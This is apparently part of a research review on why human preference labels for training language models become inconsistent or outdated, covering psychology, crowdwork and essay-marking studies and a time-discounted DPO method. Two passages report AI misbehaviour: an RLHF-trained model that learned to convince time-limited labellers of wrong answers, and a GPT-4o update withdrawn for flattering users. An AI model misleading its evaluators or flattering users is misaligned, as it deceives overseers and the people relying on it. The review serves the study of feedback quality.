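In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the labeller correctly assumed how often it acted at random. In the other column, the agent acted at random 10% of the time but did better with a labeller who thought it never acted at random. The left-hand column resembles the problem of outdated labels, because preferences suited to an erratic agent more than halved the return of a reliable one. But the simulated labellers were designed to follow the proposed model, so the simulation cannot show whether people follow it.

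Dandekar and colleagues recruited people online to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

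People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person is picked from each group, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers on average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show which video changed people's preferences. The researchers collected data from 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, mainly because many failed attention checks. They also used only the answers people said they were extremely confident in, and the videos could have affected which answers those were. Beliefs about the car may not have caused the difference, since watching a crash might make people prefer caution from any driver.

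The experiment still supports the idea that what labellers have recently seen a system do can affect how they compare its outputs. It measured which way their choices leaned, but did not test whether people with different beliefs disagree more or whether anyone's labels later became wrong. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of labelling. That would keep their beliefs current but also change their standard from one round to the next, so developers who do this should record what labellers saw and when.

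### Reading, time and expertise

Funder's and Krosnick's accounts both suggest that labellers who read less will disagree more. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read while they compared responses. They took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and blurred the text, so people had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. They recruited 300 native English speakers online, had three of them judge each pair, and paid each person $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

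Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. The participants' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time.

Many people decided before they had finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. In 54% of trials they returned to a part they had already left, most often the response they chose. This fits Kruglanski's account, in which people reach an early verdict and then confirm it, although someone who has found a good answer also has reason to check it.

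de Langis and colleagues then compared pairs of people who had agreed with pairs who had disagreed.

| Reading behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Returning to an earlier part | More common among people who agreed (p = 0.001) |
| Going back and forth between the two responses | More common among people who disagreed (p = 0.002) |
| Moves between parts | 2.42 for people who agreed, 2.56 for people who disagreed |
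| Reading time per word | 315 milliseconds for people who agreed, 338 for people who disagreed |
| Share of words read | 58% and 57%, no significant difference |

The last row shows that slower reading also went with disagreement, which counts against the prediction that skimming causes it. A likely explanation is that hard pairs both slow people down and divide them. The study was observational, so it cannot separate the difficulty of a pair from the behaviour of its readers. The blurred text also made reading harder than usual, and the researchers had removed trials in which people read less than 10% of the words.

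The differences are too small to identify bad labels. People who disagreed read about 7% more slowly on average, so the two groups must overlap heavily. A second look was associated with agreement when people returned to a response, but with disagreement when they went back and forth between responses. De Langis and colleagues nonetheless suggest flagging people who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure. A developer would need to test such a rule on new data before using it to discard labels.

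Too little time can also lead labellers to miss a real error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks, and they accepted wrong answers more often. In Funder's terms, the errors were available but had become harder to notice. The study mainly compared versions of the model, so it does not show how much extra time or expertise would have helped.

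The result suggests one way labels can become less reliable even if the rules stay the same. If a policy learns to write convincing mistakes, a labeller with the same knowledge and the same few minutes will catch fewer of them. The Google contractors who could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise faced a similar problem.

### Criteria that change during grading

Labellers can also have incomplete knowledge of their own standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. Nine professionals who worked with language models tried it, most of them on a task the researchers supplied, in which a model had to extract entity names from 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that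 matched their marks.

Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but often worked them out through the grading itself. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe two forms of it. Participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria as they saw more examples. The researchers name the same five of the nine participants as showing both forms.

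For example, two participants began with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, so they marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception. After seeing how the model behaved, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Some of the outputs they had marked as bad would have been good under the new rule. Another participant began to wonder whether extracting "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike was acceptable as long as the model dropped the hash sign, and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

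Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with previous grades, despite not believing it was bad. A consistency check would have rewarded that choice. A developer who pays or screens labellers by their consistency could therefore encourage them to keep applying a standard they have abandoned.

The study has no control group and no count of how many grades participants changed. Its participants wrote their own criteria, whereas paid labellers usually work from instructions. The participants may be more like the researchers who write those instructions. At OpenAI, for example, the InstructGPT team worked out what it wanted to measure while labelling was under way. Grading a varied sample before writing the rules might prevent some later revisions, and one participant suggested making everyone look at 20 examples first.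 Early grading would not help with kinds of output that appear only after the model changes.

### Context that arrives after the verdict

EvalGen's users changed their standards as they saw more outputs, whereas participants in an experiment on moral judgment learned a new fact about the case they had just judged. In *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* (Andrejević, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2020), 313 people saw how a fictional person had shared $10 with someone else and rated the action on a continuous scale from morally good to bad. They then learned how much the recipient had given to another person in an earlier round, and rated the same action again.

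Giving away only $2 usually looks selfish. It may look fairer if the recipient had previously given $1, and worse if the recipient had given $8. On average, participants moved their rating by 16.7% of the scale. In 22% of trials, their rating crossed the midpoint, changing from good to bad or the reverse.

For comparison, Andrejević and colleagues cite studies in which people made a moral decision twice, without new information in between, and reversed it in only 1.2% to 4.8% of trials. The difference suggests that the new fact caused most of the changes, as Funder's account would predict. However, the earlier studies used different tasks with choices between two options, and this experiment had no group that rated the action again without new context. Many people rated an even split near the midpoint, where a slight mouse movement could turn a "good" rating into a "bad" one.

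Some participants seem to have expected the context. Those who were lenient about low offers at first tended to become harsher when they learned that an offer was low compared with what the recipient had given. Others stayed lenient. A mild first rating could therefore mean tolerance or a wish to wait for more facts, and someone who saw only that rating could not tell which. The same problem arises when labellers have to choose a response, because their instructions may not let them record that the answer depends on something they don't know.

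These participants readily revised their first verdicts, contrary to what Kruglanski's account would suggest. They had little reason to resist, since nothing depended on the ratings, the experimenters asked for a new one within moments, and the participants could change the earlier verdict themselves. Labellers, by contrast, never see their stored preference labels again. A labeller who learned that the facts had changed might correct the label at once if asked, but normally nobody asks. People's willingness to update their judgments therefore helps correct old labels only if a developer sends the items back with the new information.

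### When examples become rare

People's standards can shift even when they learn no new facts and the rules stay the same. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to decide whether dots on a screen were blue. Each person judged 1,000 dots, which ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, blue dots became less common after the first 200. By the end, these people were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. People who saw a constant share of blue dots judged colours the same way throughout.

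Six further studies varied the conditions.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Experimenters said that blue dots would definitely become less common | People still called more dots blue |
| 3 | A third of the group with fewer blue dots got no extra instruction, a third were told to be consistent, and a third were told this and offered money for it | The shift appeared in all three |
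| 4 | Blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly | The shift appeared in both cases |
| 5 | Blue dots became more common | People called fewer dots blue |
| 6 | 800 faces, with threatening ones becoming rare | People saw more of the other faces as threatening |
| 7 | 240 research proposals, with unethical ones becoming rare | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The warning in Levari and colleagues' Study 2 was about the number of blue dots. In Study 3, every group that was paid was also told to be consistent, so the study does not show the effect of payment alone. The shift appeared in every group, but its size may have differed between them. The researchers tested warnings and payment only with dots, so their experiments do not show whether money would help people hold a moral standard steady. The analysis of the first study included 21 participants, though each gave many judgments.

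The effect could matter for safety labels, because harmful responses become rarer as models improve, and labellers might then begin to mark borderline responses as harmful. Asking for comparisons usually guards against changes in strictness, but not if the instructions say that a safe response must always be preferred to an unsafe one. Suppose a labeller prefers a useful but borderline answer about drug doses to a refusal. If the labeller later comes to consider that answer unsafe, they must choose the refusal, although the company has not changed its rule. None of these experiments used comparisons, so this is an inference from how people judged single items.

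In this case the newer label may be the worse one, because the company's idea of harm stayed the same while the labeller moved away from it. A developer who discarded old labels when they conflicted with new ones would keep the judgments that had drifted. With EvalGen, however, people's later criteria probably came closer to what they wanted. A developer cannot tell from a label's date which of these happened.

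### Feedback reverses the shift

Other experiments on rare targets had found the opposite. People searching simulated baggage X-rays for weapons missed more of them when weapons were rare, because they became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference, since Levari's participants had not learned whether their answers were right.

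An online repeat of the dot task included 51 people in its analysis. Each did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Half of the dots were blue in the first 200 trials and a tenth in the next 400. Once blue dots were rare, people were more likely to call a given dot blue if they got no feedback, as in Levari's studies, but less likely to if they did. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in which shades they counted as blue.

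Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their mistakes. The mix of mistakes changes when blue dots are rare. Suppose a judge gets 10% of blue dots and 10% of other dots wrong. If 50 of 100 dots are blue, the judge misses five blue dots and wrongly calls five others blue. If only ten are blue, the judge misses one and wrongly calls nine others blue. Most corrections are then for wrongly saying "blue", so the judge says it less.

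The same could happen in a labelling project where reviewers correct safety judgments. If few responses are harmful, most corrections will be for safe responses marked as harmful, and labellers may become too lenient. Labellers who get no corrections may become too strict. Lyu and colleagues compared feedback on every answer with no feedback. Real projects fall somewhere in between, since reviewers usually check only a sample of the work.

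The effect of feedback also lasted after the feedback stopped. People who did the task with feedback first were still cautious about calling dots blue when they started the version without it. In a second experiment, 48 people sorted bumpy and rounded shapes, and those who began with feedback did not widen the rare category later. A labeller's standard may therefore depend partly on the mix of items used in training, even after months of work, although the experiments tested a delay of only one task. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals checking identity cards were as prone to errors on rare cases as other people.

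Feedback also reduced the differences between participants, who each drew the line between blue and purple in a different place without it. It moved them all towards the experimenters' line, an arbitrary midpoint of the colour range. This resembles the finding that people adjust to an audience whose views they know, although these participants did not have to justify their answers to anyone. High agreement among labellers after feedback may therefore show only that they have learned the reviewer's standard.

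### Pay and effort

Levari's study paid people to resist a shift they may not have noticed. Pay might help more when the problem is a lack of effort. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid online workers different amounts to sort images and solve word puzzles. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may explain why the extra money did not make them try harder.

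Bonuses for good work can have a different effect from a higher flat rate. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that such bonuses improved proofreading. They argue that bonuses help when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people do it better if they spend more time on it. Catching a false statement in a long response is probably such a task. Deciding whether a friendly tone is better than a formal one may not be, because more time won't reveal a correct answer.

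An employer can also count errors in proofreading, whereas a developer who wants to reward good preference labels has to decide what counts as good. The usual proxies are agreement with other labellers or with a trusted reviewer. Rewarding agreement could reduce careless clicking, but it would also pay labellers to hide a minority preference and guess what others will choose. If the reviewer's answers are out of date, it would pay them to reproduce the old standard. Neither experiment involved comparing AI responses, so both are indirect evidence about preference labels.

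### Predictions and results

The theories do better at explaining why judgments change than at identifying which judge or label to distrust.

| Account | Prediction for labelling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Funder: cues must be available, noticed and used | Missing information changes verdicts | Supported by Andrejević and colleagues, whose participants often changed their ratings after learning a new fact. The share of words read did not predict agreement |
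| Kruglanski: people settle early and hold to the verdict | Labellers stop reading early and resist revision | Mixed. Many stopped early, but people revised readily when asked again |
| Krosnick: people save effort on hard or dull questions | Less effort leads to more disagreement | Not supported by de Langis and colleagues, who found slower reading where people disagreed |
| Accountability: people adapt to a known audience | Labellers converge on the reviewer's standard | Indirect support from Lyu and colleagues, who tested feedback and not justification |
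| Mayer: current concerns set the standard | Preferences shift with what is on a judge's mind | Weak support from Dandekar and colleagues, who changed people's beliefs and not their concerns |

The evidence is strongest for predicting which way labels will lean. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people about their beliefs and had them rate how toxic posts were. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A developer who knows who the labellers are can therefore expect some labels to lean in a particular direction. However, the study measured ratings of toxic language, and beliefs may matter less when people compare two recipes.

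Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, politics and education had only small effects on inconsistency. The experiments on information and motivation suggest that a judge's situation may matter more, since new facts, recent examples and feedback all changed people's answers within a session. But a developer who counts every changed answer as inconsistency would penalise the people who respond best to new facts.

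None of these experiments directly tested whether a judge's knowledge or motivation predicts which stored labels have gone out of date. EvalGen's users revised some of their grades, but the researchers did not record how many or try to predict which. Andrejević and colleagues chose the new information themselves and asked for a second rating immediately. Levari and colleagues compared early and late judgments of similar items, but the later ones were not better. In a direct test, researchers would record what labellers knew and how they worked when they chose. After the facts or rules changed on a known date, the researchers would ask the same labellers to judge the old items again and check whether the earlier records predicted which labels changed.

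## Comparisons of professional labellers with lay judges

Most experiments on knowledge and motivation tested lay people on short tasks. Paid labellers work under different conditions, which could weaken, strengthen or reverse the effects. Few studies have given the same items to both groups, so much of the evidence comes from people who grade other things, such as exam essays and medical images.

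### How the two situations differ

| | Lay judge in a psychology study | Paid labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Almost anyone who passes an attention check | People who pass a test, sometimes of agreement with the company's researchers |
| Training | A page of instructions | Practice items, often with feedback |
| Standard | The judge's own | Written instructions, which the company can change |
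| Audits | None | Reviewers check a sample of the work |
| Pay | A small fee for one session | Income that depends on keeping the job |
| Time | Usually as long as the judge likes | Often a limit or target for each task |
| Items | From one to several hundred | Thousands of similar ones |
| Relation to what is judged | Often a person whose conduct the judge may resent or excuse | Two pieces of text, usually written for someone else |

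Many people fall between these typical cases. PRISM's participants, for example, were paid but gave their own opinions about replies to their own messages. Psychologists also recruit from the online platforms that supply crowdworkers for labelling, so the same person may be a lay judge in one task and a labeller in another.

Some of the conditions have opposing effects. Audits encourage labellers to read carefully, while time limits encourage them to take shortcuts. Labellers get practice from thousands of similar items, but they also judge each new item with many earlier ones in mind. The list alone therefore cannot show whether labellers are more consistent than lay judges.

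### Applying a rule and giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call a labelling task descriptive if labellers are asked for their own opinions, and prescriptive if they are asked to apply a rule. A labeller who likes blunt answers should choose the blunt one in a descriptive task, but not in a prescriptive task whose instructions are to prefer polite answers. Most social psychology studies and the Community Alignment dataset are descriptive, while InstructGPT's labellers had a more prescriptive task.

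Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20. Agreement was no higher in a group given a short definition of hate speech (0.15), but it reached 0.78 in a group given full guidelines. A large difference in agreement between labellers and lay judges may therefore come from different instructions rather than the labellers' skill.

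Descriptive labels go out of date as people's opinions change, usually slowly and unevenly, whereas prescriptive labels can go out of date as soon as the company edits the rule for everyone.

The wording of the question affects people's judgments even when the rule stays the same. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, used rules such as an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants saw photographs of dogs and answered factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive, without knowing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if the answers indicated a prohibited feature. Other participants read the rule and judged whether each dog broke it. The researchers repeated this with photographs of clothing and meals, and with online comments.

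Asking people factual questions produced more violations than asking them to apply the rule themselves. The gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for clothing to about 20 for dogs. Someone may think a dog looks aggressive, but not aggressive enough to keep out of the building. Models trained on the factual answers also predicted more violations than people found when they applied the rule.

This result complicates storing the properties of each response so that a program can update old labels after a rule change. Suppose a developer has recorded which responses contain medical advice, and then introduces a rule against risky medical advice. A program that treats every recorded case as a violation would probably be stricter than labellers who read the new rule. The developer could check this by having labellers apply the rule to a sample and comparing their verdicts with the program's.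 Participants in the study by Balagopalan and colleagues judged single items, so the size of the gap when labellers compare two responses is unknown.

### A changed person and a changed rule

Psychologists who study how verdicts soften over time have usually looked at verdicts about people. Across three experiments in *A Tale of Two Tweets*, Dawson, Williams and Wilson (2023) told 2,296 Americans about a fictional footballer whose racist tweets had resurfaced. The tweets were two or seven years old, and he had written them at age 16 or 28.

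In the largest experiment, with 1,094 people, support for consequences such as punishment by his employer averaged about 4.2 out of 7 when the tweets were two years old and 3.7 when they were seven years old. His age when he posted them made a similar difference. Each effect was small, accounting for 3% to 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

The participants' politics also affected their judgments. In the same experiment, liberals' support for consequences averaged 5.2 when the tweets insulted Black people and 4.1 when they insulted white people, while conservatives' support averaged 3.6 and 4.0. The difference among conservatives was less reliable, since an earlier experiment with only 130 conservatives found none. In the first experiment, participants also rated how long ago the tweets felt on a scale from 0 to 100. Tweets that insulted Black people felt more distant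 to conservatives, who rated them 55, than to liberals, who rated them 40.

The softening that Dawson and colleagues found gives no reason to expect labellers to become more tolerant of old responses. The footballer may have become a better person in seven years, which is a reason to judge him less harshly, but the text of a stored response does not change. If a company bans padding, a label that favours a padded answer is wrong under the new rule, however old it is. The political differences are more relevant because they come from the judge and could affect any descriptive task on a political subject. Nobody has measured how far a detailed rule would reduce them.

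### Trained annotators, outsiders and users

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct comparison of trained and untrained annotators. One group was the Chinese company Baichuan's own annotators, who were highly educated and had been through several rounds of training. The other was hired from the general public. The comparison used 209 pairs of responses from a Baichuan model to prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Both groups could prefer either response or call the two equal.

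The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other did not. For pairs with a preferred response, Yan and colleagues report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts. These figures do not add up to 100%, so this subset must include pairs that one group called equal. When both groups picked a winner, they apparently picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5).

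Training therefore seems to have affected whether people noticed a difference more than which response they preferred. But the study does not report how often two trained annotators agreed, so the rate within the trained group may be no higher than 70%. It also does not report which group was right, although many mathematics questions have a correct answer.

Yan and colleagues then had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, which the company had picked mainly because the two groups disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the trained annotators on 64% of the pairs and the outside annotators on 44%. This is weak evidence that the trained group was more accurate, since GPT-4 makes mistakes too. The paper concludes that AI annotators are less consistent with experts because 64% is below the 70% agreement between the human groups, but this comparison is unfair because GPT-4 judged a harder set of pairs.

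Experts and lay people may also disagree because they look for different things. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Participants read a prompt and wrote criteria for a good response, then added or revised criteria after reading three responses from language models. The table gives the average number of criteria per person on four themes in the nutrition tasks.

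| Theme | Dietitians, before reading | Dietitians, after reading | Lay users, before reading | Lay users, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Clear language | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

For a prompt about breakfast cereals, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar, while a lay user wanted a list of every ingredient. The lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. A labeller without nutritional training might therefore prefer a readable plan that a dietitian would reject as dangerous.

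Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts focus on facts and lay users on presentation. The criteria people wrote before seeing any responses fit that conclusion, but after seeing them, the dietitians wrote more criteria about clear language than the lay users did. Experts' standards can therefore change as they read responses, much as the standards of EvalGen's users did.

The groups were small, and the number of criteria doesn't show how much weight people give each one. Someone with one rule about safety and four about layout may still put safety first. The participants did not compare responses, so the study cannot show how often the two groups would have chosen differently.

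An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how users' ratings can mislead a developer. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Automated evaluations looked good and a trial suggested that users liked the new model, but some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

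Users had no written standard, and they were rating replies to their own messages. A person who shares a business plan may be pleased to hear that it is brilliant, while a tester who reads many such replies is more likely to notice that the model praises every plan. However, the testers did not clearly identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI wrote its account after it knew the outcome. It did not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so one incident cannot establish how reliable such doubts are.

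### Experts with different principles

Professionals do not necessarily share a standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 language model responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists practised together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then worked alone, scoring eight qualities of each response from 1 to 5.

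The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities and was 0.27 overall, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall figure to 0.53. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts (on average, their scores were 0.60 points from the three-person mean) than about responses that risked punishing ADHD-related behaviour (0.46 points).

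Interviews after the scoring suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not seek help. The third considered users' cultures and circumstances and believed that a response should explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional.

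That belief had a large effect on scores for the "boundaries" quality. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. The first psychiatrist, who was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, gave 170 responses a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Both standards are reasonable, and more careful reading would not have made the scores match. They might have matched if the guide had specified whether a reminder was necessary, because even a psychiatrist who disagreed with the rule would have known to apply it. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the guide was prescriptive in form but left part of the task descriptive.

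These results probably exaggerate the problem for preference labels. If one psychiatrist scored every response two points lower than another, their scores would always differ, but they would prefer the same response in every pair. The agreement statistics count this constant difference as disagreement. On "boundaries", the third psychiatrist would have found most pairs equal. The psychiatrists' different priorities could still reverse some choices, such as one between a cold, safe reply and a warm, slightly risky one, but they did not compare responses directly.

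The interviews are also weaker evidence than the scores. People can come up with a philosophy afterwards that neatly explains their scores, and three people are too few to show how common each view is in psychiatry. Jafari and colleagues say that 5 is the best score on every quality, but they interpret the third psychiatrist's scores of about 4.7 and 4.8 on the two harm scales as a sign that this person saw more danger. If 5 was the best score, those scores mean the psychiatrist saw less danger. The study also had no lay judges, so it cannot show whether psychiatrists disagree more or less than other people.

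### Drift and carry-over in essay marking

Exam markers, like preference labellers, apply a written standard to a long series of similar texts, and supervisors check their work. Unlike most labelling companies, exam boards record who gave each score and when.

Some raters' severity seems to drift much more than others'. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten raters grade 134 student essays over four days, with a different random order for each rater. The study measured severity on a scale where students' ability has a standard deviation of about 1. One rater's severity moved up and down over a range of 0.58, and another became 0.46 more lenient in three days. The other eight changed by 0.2 or less.

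Lasting differences between raters were larger. Averaged over the four days, the strictest rater was about 1.3 points stricter than the most lenient one. In a project like this, average scores could shift because different raters were working, even if no individual rater's severity had changed. Uto's method assumes that severity usually changes gradually, so it may understate sudden changes. The raters also graded only 33 or 34 essays a day for four days, whereas a labelling project can run for months.

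Earlier items can also affect a judgment. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) studied 88 raters who marked 67,500 essays from a Chinese university entrance exam. Each rater had a degree in English and experience of teaching and marking. A computer distributed the essays at random, and at least two raters scored each essay out of 20.

Raters tended to score an essay higher when the scores they had just given were high. An essay received about 1.8 points more after nine high scores in a row than after nine lower ones, a difference of 40% of a standard deviation. Such runs are rare, and having four high scores among the previous nine, rather than one, added about 0.6 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. The effect of a full run of nine varied between raters, from almost nothing to 4.5 points. Part of the effect may come from periods of leniency,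 when a rater gives many high scores close together.

This carry-over is the opposite of what most laboratory studies had found. When inexperienced judges marked a few essays, they usually scored a mediocre essay higher after poor ones because it looked good by contrast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because professional raters work more automatically and exam essays on one topic are hard to tell apart. The same may be true of labellers who judge hundreds of similar responses. But professional status cannot fully explain the difference, because an earlier study found a contrast effect in a US medical licensing exam.

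More experienced raters showed less carry-over. The effect of a full run averaged about 1.7 points and fell by 0.12 points for each earlier exam a rater had worked on, so five more exams would reduce it by about a third. Experience made no clear difference to how strict a rater was on average. Carry-over was greater among raters whose scores more often differed from a colleague's by enough to require a third opinion. Zhao and colleagues take these frequent differences as a sign of lower skill, but carry-over could itself cause them, because the two raters had usually seen different essays beforehand.

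Time pressure might make carry-over worse. In a 2011 study cited by Zhao and colleagues, Yigal Attali found that the previous essay influenced a rating less when more time passed between ratings. Google's raters said they had less time per task than before, so they might now show more carry-over, but nobody has published a test of this. Randomising the order of items would turn most carry-over into noise, but sending labellers all the responses from one model in a row could turn it into a bias in favour of that model, at least with absolute ratings. Comparisons should largely avoid this problem, though it is unknown whether a run of choices for longer responses makes the next such choice more likely.

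In *Rater severity differences in English language as a second language speaking assessment*, Mohd Noh and Mohd Matore (2022) had 164 Malaysian teachers each score six recorded speaking tests. Severity varied with marking experience and with teaching experience, but it did not differ between the 102 teachers who had attended rater training and the 62 who had not. The researchers did not assign teachers to training at random, and some may have attended years earlier, so the result is weak evidence against training. It does suggest that past attendance is a poor predictor of how someone will grade.

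### Experts and rare cases

Levari and colleagues found that lay people widen a category when examples of it become rare, and Lyu and colleagues found the opposite when people received feedback. Three studies suggest that expertise does little to prevent such shifts.

In *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021), Trueblood, Eichbaum and colleagues had 96 students and 19 medical laboratory professionals judge images of white blood cells. Some images showed blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. The proportion of blast cells affected both groups, but differently. Students were more inclined to expect the common answer before examining the image, while among the professionals the proportion had more effect on how they interpreted the image. If labellers behave like these professionals, telling them not to guess may not help much, because the bias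 affects what they think they see.

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a medical image-labelling app on which users do work that closely resembles paid labelling. The 803 participants classified pictures of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles, in sets of 80. Melanomas made up half of some sets and a fifth of others. When participants received feedback and melanomas were rare, they became more reluctant to diagnose melanoma and missed more cases. Without feedback, the effect reversed but was too small to be statistically significant. These results partly agree with those of Lyu and colleagues.

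The effect of feedback also lasted into the next set, and it was as strong in the second half of that set as in the first. These effects did not differ significantly between participants with more and less medical expertise, though the app's users may have included few specialists.

In an identity-card study by Weatherford and colleagues, security professionals were no better than other people at spotting rare fakes. The professionals held a range of jobs, including checking cards at bars and building entrances. Across the study's three experiments, neither the length nor the type of their experience or training predicted how well they did. Professionals at a door may check thousands of cards without learning which fakes they missed, so they get practice but little chance to correct their mistakes. Labellers are in a similar position when reviewers check only a small sample of their work.

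### Which findings apply to paid labellers

The evidence does not show that experience generally makes graders agree more. The three psychiatrists disagreed widely, and InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with each other slightly less than an unscreened group did. Detailed instructions and feedback seem to increase agreement more reliably than years of work, even among beginners. Röttger and colleagues' participants reached high agreement with only a set of guidelines.

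The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the identity card study, where the correct answers were known, experience did not help people find the rare fakes. In the essay study, experience did reduce one error, the influence of earlier essays on an essay's score. But a rater who is less susceptible to irrelevant influences can still follow a poor rubric. Expertise also matters when detecting an error requires knowledge, as when a dietitian objects to an unsafe diet. Developers should therefore test experienced labellers on items with known answers, including rare items, and not rely on how long they have worked or how often they agree.

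Of the findings about lay judges, the effects of rare cases are the most likely to apply to professional labellers, since similar effects appear among laboratory staff, security professionals and users of a labelling app. EvalGen's users changed their criteria while grading, and labellers probably do too, since dietitians and teachers did the same. Both kinds of evidence come from judgments of single items, so the effects may be weaker when labellers compare items.

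Essay raters under exam conditions showed sequence effects in the opposite direction from those in most laboratory experiments, so the direction of these effects does not transfer reliably between settings. Agreement rates from opinion surveys do not transfer to labelling projects with detailed rules. Forgiving people for their past behaviour has no clear counterpart in judging old responses.

Other predictions, including those about fatigue and accountability, remain untested on paid labellers. Nobody has measured how quickly experienced labellers adopt a new rule. Someone who has applied the old rule to 10,000 pairs knows the task well but also has the strongest habit to break. Wolfe's participants carried the effects of earlier feedback into later work. If labellers do the same, some labels collected after a rule change would still follow the old rule, and a developer who sorted labels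 by date would count them as current.

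## Training experiments with disagreeing and outdated labels

Training experiments confirm that a model can learn the old standard when old labels outnumber new ones, and that giving recent labels more weight can prevent this. The experiments simulated the change of standard, so they show that the method can work but not how much a real project would gain. Remedies for disagreement have been less successful so far. Some reward models can identify response pairs that people disagree on, but only modestly better than guessing.

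### Giving old labels less weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) modified direct preference optimization (DPO) to give each label less weight as it ages. Their paper, *Right Now, Wrong Then*, calls this method non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

For each pair, ordinary DPO measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one:

h = β ln(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))

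Here π is the policy's probability of writing a response, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is the penalty weight. The loss is −ln σ(h), so h takes the place of the score gap in a reward model. NS-DPO multiplies this loss by a weight:

loss = −γ^(T − t − 1) × ln σ(h)

T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone gave the label, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

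Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 on two of their three datasets. With that value and labels from steps 1 to 100, a label from step 100 has a weight of 1, one from step 50 has a weight of 0.077, and one from step 1 has a weight of 0.006. If two pairs have the same h, the label from step 50 therefore affects the policy one-thirteenth as much as the label from step 100.

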